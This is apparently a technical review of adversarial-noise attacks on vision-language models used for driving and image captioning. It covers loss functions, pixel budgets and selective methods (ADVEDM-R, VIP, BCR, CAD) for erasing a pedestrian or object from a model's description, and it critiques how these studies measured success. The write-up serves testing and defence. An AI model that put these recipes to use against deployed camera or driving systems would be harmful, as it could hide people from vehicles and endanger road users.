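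The failed run is weak evidence against end-to-end attacks in general, because NVIDIA's end-to-end attack succeeded on PaliGemma 2 after twenty adjustments. Unlike an end-to-end attack, an encoder-only attack can't target the answer "no pedestrians", because its loss doesn't involve text. The loss also gives every part of the encoding equal weight. In LLaVA-1.5, a pedestrian about ten metres away covers less than three of the 576 tokens, roughly half a percent of the image, so the loss does little to direct an untargeted attack at the pedestrian. If the pedestrian disappears from the description, it is probably because the whole scene has changed.

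### Four open models and a thousand random pairs

Zini and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and randomly paired each with another as its target. They attacked four open models at three budgets and asked each model to describe the altered images in one sentence. They used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to compare the descriptions. A targeted attack succeeded if the new description meant roughly the same as the target image's description. An untargeted attack succeeded if the new description differed in meaning from the original. The table gives average success rates over four runs, in percent.

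| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.10 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

Changing a model's output is much easier than forcing a specific output. The random pairs made the targeted task hard, since the attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. An attacker who chooses the target would probably do better. In the study's example, Granite-Vision described a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance after changes of at most 0.05. A system searching for tanks would have missed this one but would still have reported a vehicle.

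Phi-3.5 may be less resistant to targeted attacks than its results suggest. The attacks succeeded in only 1.6% to 2% of cases, and Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust. Even some of those successes could be coincidence. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the standard version of ImageNet are dog breeds, so if the sample had the same mix, around 1.4% of random pairs would show two dogs, and the judge might match their descriptions without any attack. But the untargeted attack succeeded on Phi-3.5 in at least 93% of cases, so the noise clearly affected the model. The targeted attack usually failed to find noise that produced a particular description, and a different search might succeed.

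### How faint the noise was

Zini and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible, a claim that is easier to check if the budgets are converted to brightness levels. For comparison, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of encoders built to resist attack, tests captions and answers at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Budget ε | Largest change, in levels of 255 | Range open to a mid-grey value of 128 |
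|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 126 to 130 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 124 to 132 |
| 0.05 | about 13 | 115 to 141 |
| 0.10 | about 26 | 102 to 154 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 77 to 179 |

A change of 51 levels is hard to call imperceptible if many pixels change by that much. On a plain surface such as sky or asphalt, it would look like coarse grain. The pictured tank example used the smallest of the study's three budgets, which is still more than three times 4/255.

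The actual changes to the pixels may have been smaller than the limits allowed. The study describes its attack as an iterated form of FGSM, which takes signed steps, but its printed algorithm subtracts the gradient itself. If the attack used the raw gradient, many pixels may never have reached the limit, and raising it would then have made little difference. That could explain why the results for Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5 barely changed between 0.10 and 0.20, but the attack may also have already reached its maximum effect at 0.10. The study reports only the limit, so readers can't tell how large the changes were. Anyone publishing such a test should include the average and largest actual change, along with some of the altered images at full size.

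Noise far below 51 levels can be enough to fool a model with an ordinary encoder. In *Sim-CLIP* (2024), LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder had no resistance to targeted noise of at most 4/255 (4 levels). The same noise largely failed when the researchers replaced the encoder with one that had gone through adversarial training, or training on attacked images. A result that appears only at 51 levels is therefore little evidence of how faint noise affects a model.

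### A changed description and a missing person

The judge compared two sentences for their general meaning, so it can misclassify the error that matters on a road, which is failing to report a person. Suppose the original description is "A woman crosses in front of a tram." If the altered image produces "A crowd watches a parade", the attack counts as a success, although the model still reports people. If it produces "A tram waits at a junction", the judge might rate the meaning as the same and record a failure, although the description no longer mentions the woman. The success rates of 93% and above therefore don't estimate how often the models would miss a pedestrian, and could be too high or too low. Using ImageNet makes the rates even harder to apply to street scenes, because many of its photographs show one large object, while a pedestrian on a street is often small and one of many things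 in view.

The study also gives no error rate for the judge. Giving the judge two descriptions of the same unaltered image would help to estimate one. If the model that writes the descriptions always picks the most likely next word, the tester has to vary the wording of the request slightly to avoid getting identical descriptions. The reported standard deviations, about one percentage point or less for the untargeted attacks, don't replace this check because they measure how much the results varied between runs. A judge that makes the same kind of mistake every time can produce very stable results.

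Zini and colleagues also did not test random noise of the same strength. This control is essential at ε = 0.20, because noise of 51 levels could change some descriptions by itself. Random noise would probably matter less at ε = 0.05, which is another reason to give most weight to the results at this smallest budget.

### Noise that has to survive a drive

In a moving car, the picture changes several times a second, and the instructions can change too. Zhang and colleagues, a team led from Beihang University, designed the attack ADvLM for these conditions. It adds the same noise to every frame in a sequence and looks for noise that works across many frames and many wordings of the instruction. In symbols, the noise δ maximises the sum, over frames *v* and wordings *t*, of

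log *p*( *y*\* | *v* + δ, *t* ),

where *y*\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants and *p* is the probability that the model gives it.

The researchers obtained the wordings by having GPT-4V rephrase each instruction, for example "turn left at the intersection" as "turn left ahead", and selecting versions that differed in expression but not in meaning. They chose the frames using attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the model's processing. They started with the first frame and repeatedly added the one whose map least resembled the average map of those already chosen, so that the noise had to work on varied views. They also simulated changes of perspective to add variety.

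The researchers had full access to the three driving models they attacked. DriveLM and Dolphins answered questions from extended versions of their own datasets, and LMDrive drove a simulated car on short routes in the simulator CARLA. The noise could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 26 of 256 levels. The attack's frame selection could contribute to the result only for Dolphins, because the other two models don't process several frames together.

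On DriveLM, ADvLM lowered a combined score for answer quality from 56.55 to 39.58. With the same budget, ordinary PGD lowered it to 42.49 and one-step FGSM had almost no effect. On Dolphins, the only model where the choice of frames could matter, ADvLM did only slightly better than PGD, lowering the score from 42.63 to 32.99, compared with 33.60 for PGD. In a further test on Dolphins, which seems to have used noise made on another model, the score was 39.54 with the number of key frames the researchers chose, and 42.31 and 41.67 with two other numbers. Because ADvLM lost most of its effect in this test when the number of frames changed, part of its lead may come from tuning.

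The varied wordings appear to matter more. The researchers tested DriveLM again with several equivalent wordings for each question and averaged the scores.

| Wordings per question | Clean score | Score under PGD | Score under ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.55 | 42.49 | 39.58 |
| 3 | 56.79 | 49.14 | 44.78 |
| 5 | 57.16 | 55.49 | 50.54 |

With five wordings, PGD took less than 2 points off the clean score, and ADvLM took off 6.6, compared with 17 for a single wording. Noise tuned to one question can therefore lose much of its effect on another, even if the two questions mean the same thing. The exact figures may be unreliable, though. If the five wordings include the same three, PGD must have raised the score on the other two by about 7 points, which would be strange for an attack.

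The combined score mixes accuracy, a comparison of the wording with a reference answer, and a grade from ChatGPT, so a change in it doesn't show what the model got wrong. Accuracy alone fell from 71.43% to 52.38%, which matches 30 and 22 correct answers out of 42. Some of the other accuracy figures don't fit a total of 42, but the match suggests that a few questions may have had a large effect on accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that some models answer mostly from the text. Such a model can keep its score under attack while failing to detect what is on the road.

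The answers were more fluent under ADvLM than under PGD (language scores of 33.19 and 28.43). Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes ADvLM more dangerous, because a driver would take longer to notice that something is wrong. That is plausible, but they did not test it with drivers.

### From wrong answers to wrong turns

In the closed-loop simulator test, averaged over five repetitions, LMDrive's score for collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.83 to 2.95 under ADvLM, and its score for collisions with fixed objects rose from 1.99 to 6.87. LMDrive also ran more red lights and left the road more often. On one route, the car veered into a petrol station. PGD increased how often LMDrive left the road by nearly the same amount as ADvLM did, but raised the score for collisions with vehicles by less than a third as much.

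CARLA's driving benchmark also records collisions with pedestrians, but the published results don't list them separately. They include an overall infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each offence. The score dropped from 0.787 to 0.599, which could reflect collisions with pedestrians, other offences, or both. Even a collision wouldn't prove that the model missed the pedestrian, because the car may have detected the person and still hit them after swerving off the road.

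Zhang and colleagues then tested the attack on a real vehicle, a small automated test platform that took its high-level commands from Dolphins. Given the instruction "go straight", the vehicle left its intended route in 7 of 10 attacked runs and in none of 10 clean ones. Only two of the seven deviations set off a warning and braking within half a second. The difference between attacked and clean runs is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but with so few runs, the true rate of deviation under attack could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

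In the test on a physical car, the researchers' software generated the noise during the drive and added it digitally to the model's input, so an attacker would need access to the car's computer or to the data coming from its camera. Zhang and colleagues report that under attack the camera failed to capture critical features of the road, but the noise was added after the camera had taken the picture, so the failure was more likely in the model. They did no runs with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the deviation came from the calculated pattern. They also did not measure whether the model noticed people in the vehicle test.

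### Driving captions and better encoders

Fime, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles with Vision-Language Models*, compared the resistance of four encoders to targeted and untargeted attacks on captions of driving scenes. The encoders were the original CLIP and three adversarially trained versions of it, TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP. Resistance varied noticeably between encoders and datasets, and Sim-CLIP performed best. Two of the study's five authors, Hossain and Imteaj, also developed Sim-CLIP, so an independent replication would be useful.

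The models in this comparison wrote detailed descriptions of the scene, a task closer to reporting a pedestrian than choosing a driving action is. But the main finding concerns the captions' overall accuracy, and a caption could stay mostly accurate while omitting the one person on the crossing. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, gives examples of how specific these errors can be. Under targeted noise of 4/255, LLaVA with the FARE encoder still described a horse in the snow correctly, but with the TeCoA encoder it once called the horse a dog.

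*On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) is more reassuring. It found that VLMs trained specifically to recognise traffic signs, keep a car in its lane and detect vehicles were more robust than conventional networks to attacks not used in training. The tasks did not include detecting pedestrians. The strength of such evidence depends heavily on which model the attack was computed for. Noise computed for a conventional network tests whether the attack transfers to the VLM, which is easier to withstand than noise computed for the VLM itself. *AutoTrust* (Xing et al., 2025) found both general and driving-specific VLMs susceptible to adversarial attacks, so training a model for driving does not seem to be enough protection.

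### Making the noise test count pedestrians

A tester with access to the whole model can make the missing measurement by changing the loss. The model is asked whether a pedestrian is present, and the loss uses its scores for "yes" and "no" instead of "go" and "stop". The test then shows directly whether the noise changes the answer to "no" on frames where the model correctly said "yes" without it. The tester should also reword the question in several ways and ask for an open-ended description, because the DriveLM results show that the effect can fade quickly when the question changes. If the noise works only with the original question, how serious the finding is depends on the product's exact prompt.

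It is best to start at 2/255 and 4/255 and raise the budget from there, reporting the result at each level. A model that first fails at 4/255 has a much more serious weakness than one that first fails at 51/255, but a success rate reported only at the largest budget would not show the difference.

The altered image must also go through the same steps as a real one. During the calculation, colour values can take fractions of a level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so a change of 0.4 levels disappears when the file is saved. Resizing can weaken the noise further. The tester should save the image in the format the system normally receives and load it again before asking the model about it.

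At the 100 seconds per image that Zini and colleagues needed for Qwen2.5-VL, 200 frames would take about five and a half hours on one high-end graphics card. This estimate is for the encoder-only attack; a loss based on "yes" and "no" requires a slower calculation through the whole model. A tester could run the encoder-only attack on every frame to find out how easily the model's descriptions break down, then use the end-to-end attack on a smaller random sample to measure how often the model denies that the pedestrian is there.

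## Testing whether one person can be erased from the model's description

The noise that Zini and colleagues computed usually changed the whole description, which can reveal an attack. A selective attack removes only the pedestrian from the description and leaves the street, the traffic light and the parked cars. Someone who reads the description without seeing the image has no reason to doubt it, and a program that checks whether it fits a road scene will accept it.

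In an example from *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on models that direct cars and robot arms, a driving model noted a green light, a truck ahead and cars in the left lane, and decided to continue straight at a safe distance. After an ordinary attack on the encoder, it described a plate of fruit and a cat and could not make a driving decision. After a selective attack, it still reported the green light but found "no vehicles or pedestrians ahead" and recommended accelerating. The model hadn't mentioned a pedestrian before any attack either, so the selective attack apparently removed the truck from its description.

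On general photographs, three older attacks removed the chosen object from the description in 74% to 85% of cases, about as often as the selective attack (77%). On road scenes, the older attacks led to a valid but wrong driving decision in only 14% to 20% of cases, while the selective attack did so in 75% of cases on one dataset and 81% on another. Part of this gap arises because invalid answers count as failed attacks. An invalid answer could still cause harm, depending on how the car responds to it.

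### Three ways to hide one region

Three published methods search for selective noise in small steps, much like projected gradient descent. They calculate the loss from the model's encoders and don't need the language model. They differ in what they do to the tokens that contain the target.

ADVEDM-R, the removal version of ADVEDM, first locates the target by comparing each image square with the encoded word for it, such as "pedestrian", and marking the most similar squares. The first of three loss terms moves the encoder's summary of the whole image away from that word. The second moves the vectors at the marked squares towards those from a copy of the image with the marked squares blacked out. The third keeps each of the other squares' vectors, multiplied by the attention it receives, close to its original value. When the researchers left out the third term in a test on 100 images, the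 share of objects that stayed in the description fell to about 35%.

VIP, which Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, designed to protect private information, restricts what the rest of the encoder can learn from a chosen box. In each layer, an attention weight determines how much information one token takes from another, and the other token's value vector holds the content it takes. VIP minimises

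Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) + λ Σ ‖*V*(*j*)‖,

where *j* runs over the tokens in the box and *i* over all tokens, *A* is the attention weight, *V* is the value vector and λ sets the balance between the two terms. This only works while each token still mainly describes its own square. When the researchers extended the loss from 24 to 32 layers of one encoder, the model BLIP-2 detected 65% of the targets again, compared with 6% before.

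Value vectors are also useful for changing a single object. In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the encoder's output vectors mix in so much of the overall scene that they are poorly suited to changing one object, while the value vectors in its last layer stay closer to the local content. Their attack turns one object into another, such as a dog into a cat, rather than removing it. But convincingly changing a pedestrian into a bollard would be as bad as removing the pedestrian.

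The most recent of the three removal methods is background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), which Guesmi and Shafique presented in *Do Not Leave a Gap* in March 2026. BCR leaves the target's tokens at normal strength but makes them resemble the background. Its statistical term is

‖μ(region) − μ‖² + ‖σ(region) − σ‖²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vectors. A "dictionary" term pulls each vector in the region towards a weighted average of background vectors, so that a square on a pedestrian's coat might end up encoded as a mixture of wall and road. A preservation term keeps the background vectors as they were in the clean image, and a small smoothness term discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

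### Scoring a selective removal

Guesmi and Shafique use a parser to extract the objects from the model's captions of the clean and altered images, then compare the two lists. Concealment success is 1 if the target appears in the clean caption but not in the altered one, and 0 otherwise. Preservation is the share of objects in the clean caption that also appear in the altered one. Grounded hallucination is the share of objects in the altered caption that are new and that a separate detector, GLIP, can't find in the image.

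Suppose the clean caption is "A woman crosses the street between a tram and a bicycle, past a bench." After an attack meant to erase the woman, the caption is "A tram and a bicycle stand on the street near a traffic light and a dog." The photograph contains a traffic light, which the clean caption left out, but no dog.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment success | "woman" only in the clean caption | 1 |
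| Preservation, by the published formula | street, tram and bicycle, out of 5 objects | 60% |
| Preservation without the target | the same 3, out of 4 objects | 75% |
| Grounded hallucination | the dog, out of 5 objects | 20% |

The published formula counts the woman as a loss, so even a perfect removal from this caption would score only 80%. The preservation rate in *ADVEDM* has the same form. If a caption lists three objects, a perfect removal scores 67%, which is also ADVEDM-R's average. That average could mean that the attack removed a third of the other objects, or far fewer. Preservation rates should exclude the target.

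Word matching can also give wrong results for people. If the clean caption contains "person" and the altered one contains "pedestrian", the formula counts a success even though the model still reports someone. If an attack erases one of two pedestrians, "person" may remain in the caption, and the formula counts a failure. A tester should treat all words for people as equivalent and ask the model how many people there are and where. It is also safer to run the detector on the clean image when checking for new objects, because the noise might affect the detector too.

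Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured concealment by asking the model directly whether the target was in the image, rather than relying on captions. This makes it harder for the attack to succeed. They did not report asking matching questions about objects outside the box. The answers would show whether the model had simply become more likely to answer "no".

### What the experiments measured

Each range below covers the models used in that test. "Target hidden" means that the model doesn't mention the target, both for ADVEDM-R on photographs and for the two methods in the BCR comparison. For ADVEDM-R on road scenes, it means that the model makes a valid but wrong driving decision. In VIP's own test, it means that the model fails to detect the target when asked.

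| Test | Pixel limit | Target hidden | Objects kept | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVEDM-R, 1,000 COCO photographs, 5 models | 8/255 | 74–81% | 64–71% | not reported |
| ADVEDM-R, 200 road scenes, 4 models | 8/255 | 62–86% | not reported | not reported |
| VIP, 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 3 models | none | 90–98% | not reported | not reported |
| VIP in the BCR comparison, ImageNet | 51/255 | 93–98% | 57–62% | 41–48% |
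| BCR, ImageNet | 51/255 | 92–98% | 81–86% | 14–19% |
| VIP in the BCR comparison, COCO | 51/255 | 80–88% | 42–48% | 52–58% |
| BCR, COCO | 51/255 | 89–95% | 77–82% | 18–23% |

None of the three studies reports how many of its targets were people. Only three of the 1,000 categories in the standard version of ImageNet are people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver), so a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about three such targets. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, includes many people, but the results don't separate people from other objects.

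Only ADVEDM-R was tested on driving scenes, using 100 from each of two datasets. The targets were common road objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The results are again not broken down by object type, so the success rate for pedestrians could be well above or below the average. The models used to test ADVEDM-R, VIP and BCR, which include LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and the driving model Dolphins, date from about 2023.

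The targets were also much larger than a distant pedestrian. VIP's boxes covered 62% to 63% of the image on average, while a pedestrian ten metres away covers about half a percent. ADVEDM-R marks the most similar fifth of all squares. With a pedestrian that small, most of the marked squares would show something else, and the attack might remove much more than the pedestrian. The driving tests don't show whether this happens. The researchers didn't measure preservation there because driving answers don't list every object.

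ADVEDM-R hid targets less reliably when the noise limit was lowered to 4/255, but limits of 12/255 and above noticeably damaged the description of other objects. A tester should therefore plot concealment and preservation together at each limit. The researchers also tested the attack without access to the target model, using four public encoders and a limit of 16/255. On 100 COCO photographs, it removed the target from 58% of descriptions by GPT-4o, 55% by Gemini 2.0 and 60% by Claude 3.5, and kept 70% of the objects on average.

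VIP's main results come from attacks with no limit on how much each pixel could change. With a limit of 20/255, BLIP-2 still detected 31% of the targets and InstructBLIP 40%. Captions for the clean and altered images had a similarity of only 0.30 to 0.51 on one standard scale, where 1 is the maximum, although Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe the rest of the image's meaning as intact. Some drop is inevitable when the hidden region fills most of the picture. The attack took between one and about four minutes per image on average, which would be practical for stored photographs but not for a live camera.

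Guesmi and Shafique claim that BCR preserves up to 86% of the other objects and hallucinates up to three times fewer than VIP. But in 23 of the 24 attacked combinations of method, model and dataset, the preservation and hallucination rates add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, and in the example above the rates add up to 80%. It would happen if the two captions always contained the same number of objects and GLIP never found any of the new ones. It seems more likely that someone calculated one rate from the other, in which case the hallucination rates add no independent evidence.

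The exception is VIP on LLaVA with ImageNet, where the figures are 62% and 48%. This result also gives the only ratio above three (48% compared with 14% for BCR). The other five ratios lie between 2.3 and 2.9, and this one would be 2.7 if the 48% should have been 38%.

The 86% is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which counts each hidden target as a lost object. BCR hid the target in 98% of those images, so even if nothing else disappeared, the clean captions would have needed about seven objects each for preservation to reach 86%. That is a lot for photographs that often show one large object. The researchers may have left the target out of the count, since they refer to "non-target objects."

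Guesmi and Shafique may also have put VIP at a disadvantage by running it under a limit of 51/255. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues had found that this limit made VIP worse at preserving the description, with caption similarity on InstructBLIP falling from 0.30 without a limit to 0.18 with it.

### Does a gap make the model invent things?

Guesmi and Shafique attribute the difference between the methods to the tokens the language model receives. The model was trained on tokens that together formed a coherent picture, so when an attack weakens the tokens of one region, the model fills the gap with something plausible for the scene. BCR leaves no gap because its tokens look like ordinary background. In one example, the target is a person near pigeons and a park bench. After VIP, InstructBLIP described an abstract painting and mentioned a fire hydrant, but after BCR it described the pigeons and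 the bench without the person.

This is plausible, but the experiments change several things at once. BCR acts on later layers than VIP and has a term that explicitly protects the background. Results for ADVEDM-R suggest that such a term matters a great deal. ADVEDM-R pulls the target's vectors towards those of a blacked-out area, which should create the kind of gap that BCR avoids, yet it kept far more objects than the older attacks, whose averages were 11% to 19%. The question remains open because the ADVEDM-R study doesn't report invented objects. A fairer test would add BCR's background term to VIP and run both attacks on the same layers, at a noise level where they hide the target equally often.

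Tests of BCR's components give mixed evidence for the explanation. Removing the statistical or the dictionary term increased hallucination, as the explanation predicts. But when Guesmi and Shafique applied the full method to early, middle and late layers, concealment rose from 22% to 41% and 91%, and hallucination also rose, from 7% to 11% and 18%. They describe the late layers as giving lower hallucination, which contradicts their figures. BCR can also make the model report objects that aren't there. In an underwater scene, the model replaced the target with a sea urchin, which was plausible on a coral reef but wasn't in the picture.

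Other work shows that missing image tokens don't always make a model invent objects. In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), a model wrongly reported an apple and an orange. When the researchers set the image tokens most closely connected with those words to zero, the model stopped mentioning both fruits and instead named a kiwi that was really in the image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), deleting 75% of the image tokens at random lowered accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test for invented objects, by only about 3%. These results limit Guesmi and Shafique's explanation but don't refute it, because both experiments removed tokens after the encoder had finished, whereas VIP changes what happens inside it.

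A model can also invent things when no region is empty. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang and colleagues moved every visual token of a film scene towards the matching token of a video of someone peeling a potato. Asked for the main object or activity, the model answered "banana", which was in neither video. They also tested a different attack, adapted from earlier work. As the limit on pixel changes rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images in which the model denied seeing the original object grew from 7.5% to 31%, but the model almost never named the intended new one. They describe the resulting answers as uncertain.

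A tester needs to know what the model would say about the same street without the pedestrian. Models sometimes name an object from context alone after its visual information is gone, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). For *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers removed one object from each of several COCO photographs and filled in the background to identify images where the model still reported the object. Such an edited image would also work as a control for a selective attack. If the model reports a nonexistent dog in both the attacked image and the edited one, the attack probably didn't cause the error. Running the attack on an empty stretch of pavement would show how much it changes the description when there is nobody to hide.

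### The same noise as a privacy tool

VIP and BCR are also meant to help people hide things in their own pictures. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues consider photographs that someone shares with friends but doesn't want a VLM to describe to strangers. Blurring a face would spoil the picture for the friends too, but the noise should leave it recognisable to them. Guesmi and Shafique also want human viewers to still be able to read the image and use it as evidence.

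The method is the same whether someone hides their own face or a pedestrian in a car's camera feed. Privacy is the harder goal because the owner of a photograph can't know which models will process it or what people will ask about it. Guesmi and Shafique concede that repeated yes/no questions about the hidden region may still extract information. An attacker who knows which model a car uses only has to change its answer to the prompt built into the product.

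When the model substitutes another object for the person, the consequences also differ between privacy and driving. In one variant of VIP, LLaVA output "bird" instead of "hen", which would reveal part of what the owner wanted to hide. On a road, a car would probably still brake if the model identified a pedestrian as a cyclist, but it might not if the model identified the pedestrian as a bollard on the pavement. The test record should therefore include what the model output in the person's place.

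## Testing a model whose internals are hidden

A company that buys a driving assistant or a camera-analysis service can usually send it images and read the answers, but can't inspect the model. Most of the noise attacks described so far need gradients, which a hidden model doesn't provide. A tester can instead compute the noise on a surrogate, a similar model whose gradients are available, and check whether it also works on the hidden model.

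### Why noise made on one model can work on another

Noise can transfer if two models react to some of the same small changes in the same way, and very little agreement is enough. Suppose two linear models multiply each of the 338,688 values in a 336×336 colour image by a weight, and the weights are all the same size but differ in sign. A tester changes every value by ε in the direction that moves the surrogate's score as intended. If the two models' weights have the same sign for only 51% of the values, the hidden model's score shifts 2% as far as it would under noise computed for that model. That is still almost 12 times the typical shift from random noise of the same strength.

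Related models probably agree far more than this, especially if they share a public encoder. If the surrogate has the hidden model's encoder, the test is grey-box, even if the study calls it black-box. Models with different encoders may still have learned similar features from similar collections of captioned photographs.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, supports the idea of shared features. They started with random pixels and adjusted them until several public versions of CLIP matched the image with the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. Grok 4.2, a commercial model not used in the calculation, generated a realistic picture of Musk smoking from this image. Noise that contains traces of its target should work on many models that can recognise the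 target.

### An attack on perception, prediction and planning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD) in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (January 2025). They believe it is the first black-box attack designed for driving VLMs. CAD computes its adversarial noise on CLIP, so it needs no queries to the hidden model.

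CAD first has GPT-4o write a false account of the scene, working backwards from a bad driving plan to a wrong prediction that would justify the plan, and then to a wrong perception that would justify the prediction. For example, the plan might be to keep the car's speed, the prediction that the crossing will stay empty, and the perception that nobody is at the kerb. The noise makes the image match this account. Wang and colleagues argue that later stages of reasoning may correct an isolated error in perception, so they attack all three stages together.

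CLIP also compares the clean image with the phrases "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and the noise tries to reverse the verdict. A final term makes the altered image's encoding less similar to the original's. With δ for the noise, *v* for CLIP's image encoder, *t* for the encoded false account and *H* for the safety term, CAD minimises

α(1 − cos(*v*(*x* + δ), *t*)) + β*H* + γ cos(*v*(*x* + δ), *v*(*x*)),

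where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and α, β and γ are weights.

The safety term doesn't always help to hide a pedestrian. If CLIP classifies a street with a pedestrian as safe, the noise pushes the image towards "unsafe", which might make the driving model drive more cautiously. CAD targets any harmful error, so its results provide little evidence about omissions.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with a budget of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels. Six of the models answered driving questions, and their scores below are benchmark scores for those answers. The seventh, LMDrive, drove in the CARLA simulator. AnyAttack was the strongest earlier attack on the six question-answering models.

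| Model | Clean score | Under AnyAttack | Under CAD | Relative drop under CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.9 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 23% |
| DriveLM | 53.6 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 14% |
| InstructBLIP | 41.7 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 22% |
| LLaVA | 45.5 | 39.1 | 36.9 | 19% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.2 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 39.6 | 33.9 | 29% |
| LMDrive (driving score) | 49.3 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 19% |

The study claims an average gain of 13.43% over earlier attacks. Recalculating from its tables gives almost the same number if "gain" means the difference, in percentage points, between CAD's average relative drop in scores and the average for ten earlier attacks. Most of those ten had little effect on these models. On the six question-answering models, CAD lowered scores by 19.6% on average and AnyAttack, its strongest competitor, lowered them by 13.05%, a difference of about 6.5 points. None of these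 figures measures how often the models missed people.

On Dolphins, the score for questions about objects fell from 30.2 to 16.7, the largest relative drop of the six question types. DriveLM's accuracy stayed at exactly 70%, but a separate score for how well its answers matched the reference fell by half, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the attack's effect.

The models were also less hidden than "black-box" suggests. Dolphins contains CLIP's encoder, and Wang and colleagues tuned the weights α, β and γ on Dolphins, using the same benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the false accounts, graded many of the answers and was one of the models attacked. GPT-4o's drop of 29%, the largest of all, would be more convincing with a different grader.

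In the simulator, the researchers altered the camera image once every 50 frames. LMDrive completed 54.6% of its route on average, compared with 59.3% without the attack, but results without the attack varied by 6.7 points between runs. The attack had a clearer effect on the infraction score, which fell from 0.86 to 0.77, where a lower score means more or worse offences.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on two small robot vehicles on a track they had built. Dolphins output commands such as "Keep going straight", and a language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The attack used printed patches on a stop sign and on another robot vehicle. The vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision (72%) when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 (11%) when there were. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but there were no runs with ordinary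 stickers of the same size for comparison. Because the patches were on a sign and a vehicle, the trials also didn't test whether the model detected people.

Wang and colleagues also built CADA, a set of 18,808 attacked question-answer pairs for testing other models. The set was made from 4,702 clean pairs, each attacked at four strengths, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Of the attacked pairs, 18,248 have noise over whole images or videos, and the other 560 have patches on pictures of traffic signs. At the weakest noise, about 5 brightness levels, DriveLM's score fell from 53.6 to 48.2. Noise four times as strong lowered it only to 47.0. A random-noise control would help show how much of the first drop came from the attack rather than from noise in general.

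Testers can use CADA without computing noise themselves, but its noise is fixed, so a model that does well on it has withstood only those particular images. A developer could even train a model on them. CADA would be more useful for testing whether models miss people if someone selected the frames with pedestrians and added a direct question about whether a person is present.

### Disrupting the connection between frames

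CAD treats a video as a set of images to alter. The spatial-temporal attack by Bin Jahlan and colleagues also makes neighbouring frames look less related, so that the model fails to track what moved and in what order. ADvLM, by contrast, searches for noise that keeps working as the view changes.

The attack first uses two VLMs, Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA, to caption the video. CLIP selects the three captions that fit the video best, then the 60 frames that best match those captions. An object detector draws boxes around the road users and other objects in these frames. In the first stage, the attack uses a surrogate model called TCL to compute noise within the boxes, which makes each frame match the captions less closely.

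The second stage uses another surrogate, the video model LanguageBind. It adds noise only where the boxes differ between neighbouring frames, which is mostly where something has moved. The noise lowers the average of

cos(*E*(frame *k*), *E*(frame *k* + 1)),

where *E* is LanguageBind's encoder. It is also supposed to move the whole video away from its captions, although the paper describes this as maximising their similarity, which would do the opposite. Anyone reproducing the attack should check the sign.

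The table gives success rates for 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes, both driving datasets. The rates are again based on word overlap with the original description.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
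| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the jump in success rate on the first two models to the broken connection between frames. But the second stage also adds more noise and a second surrogate, and either could raise the success rate without affecting how the model relates frames over time. On BDD100K, the altered frames' similarity to the originals fell from 0.93 after the first stage to 0.82 after the second, where 1 means identical. Ordinary PGD, computed on TCL alone, succeeded on 47.2% of videos with Video-LLaVA, more than the first stage did. A fair comparison would run PGD on both surrogates with the same total amount of noise.

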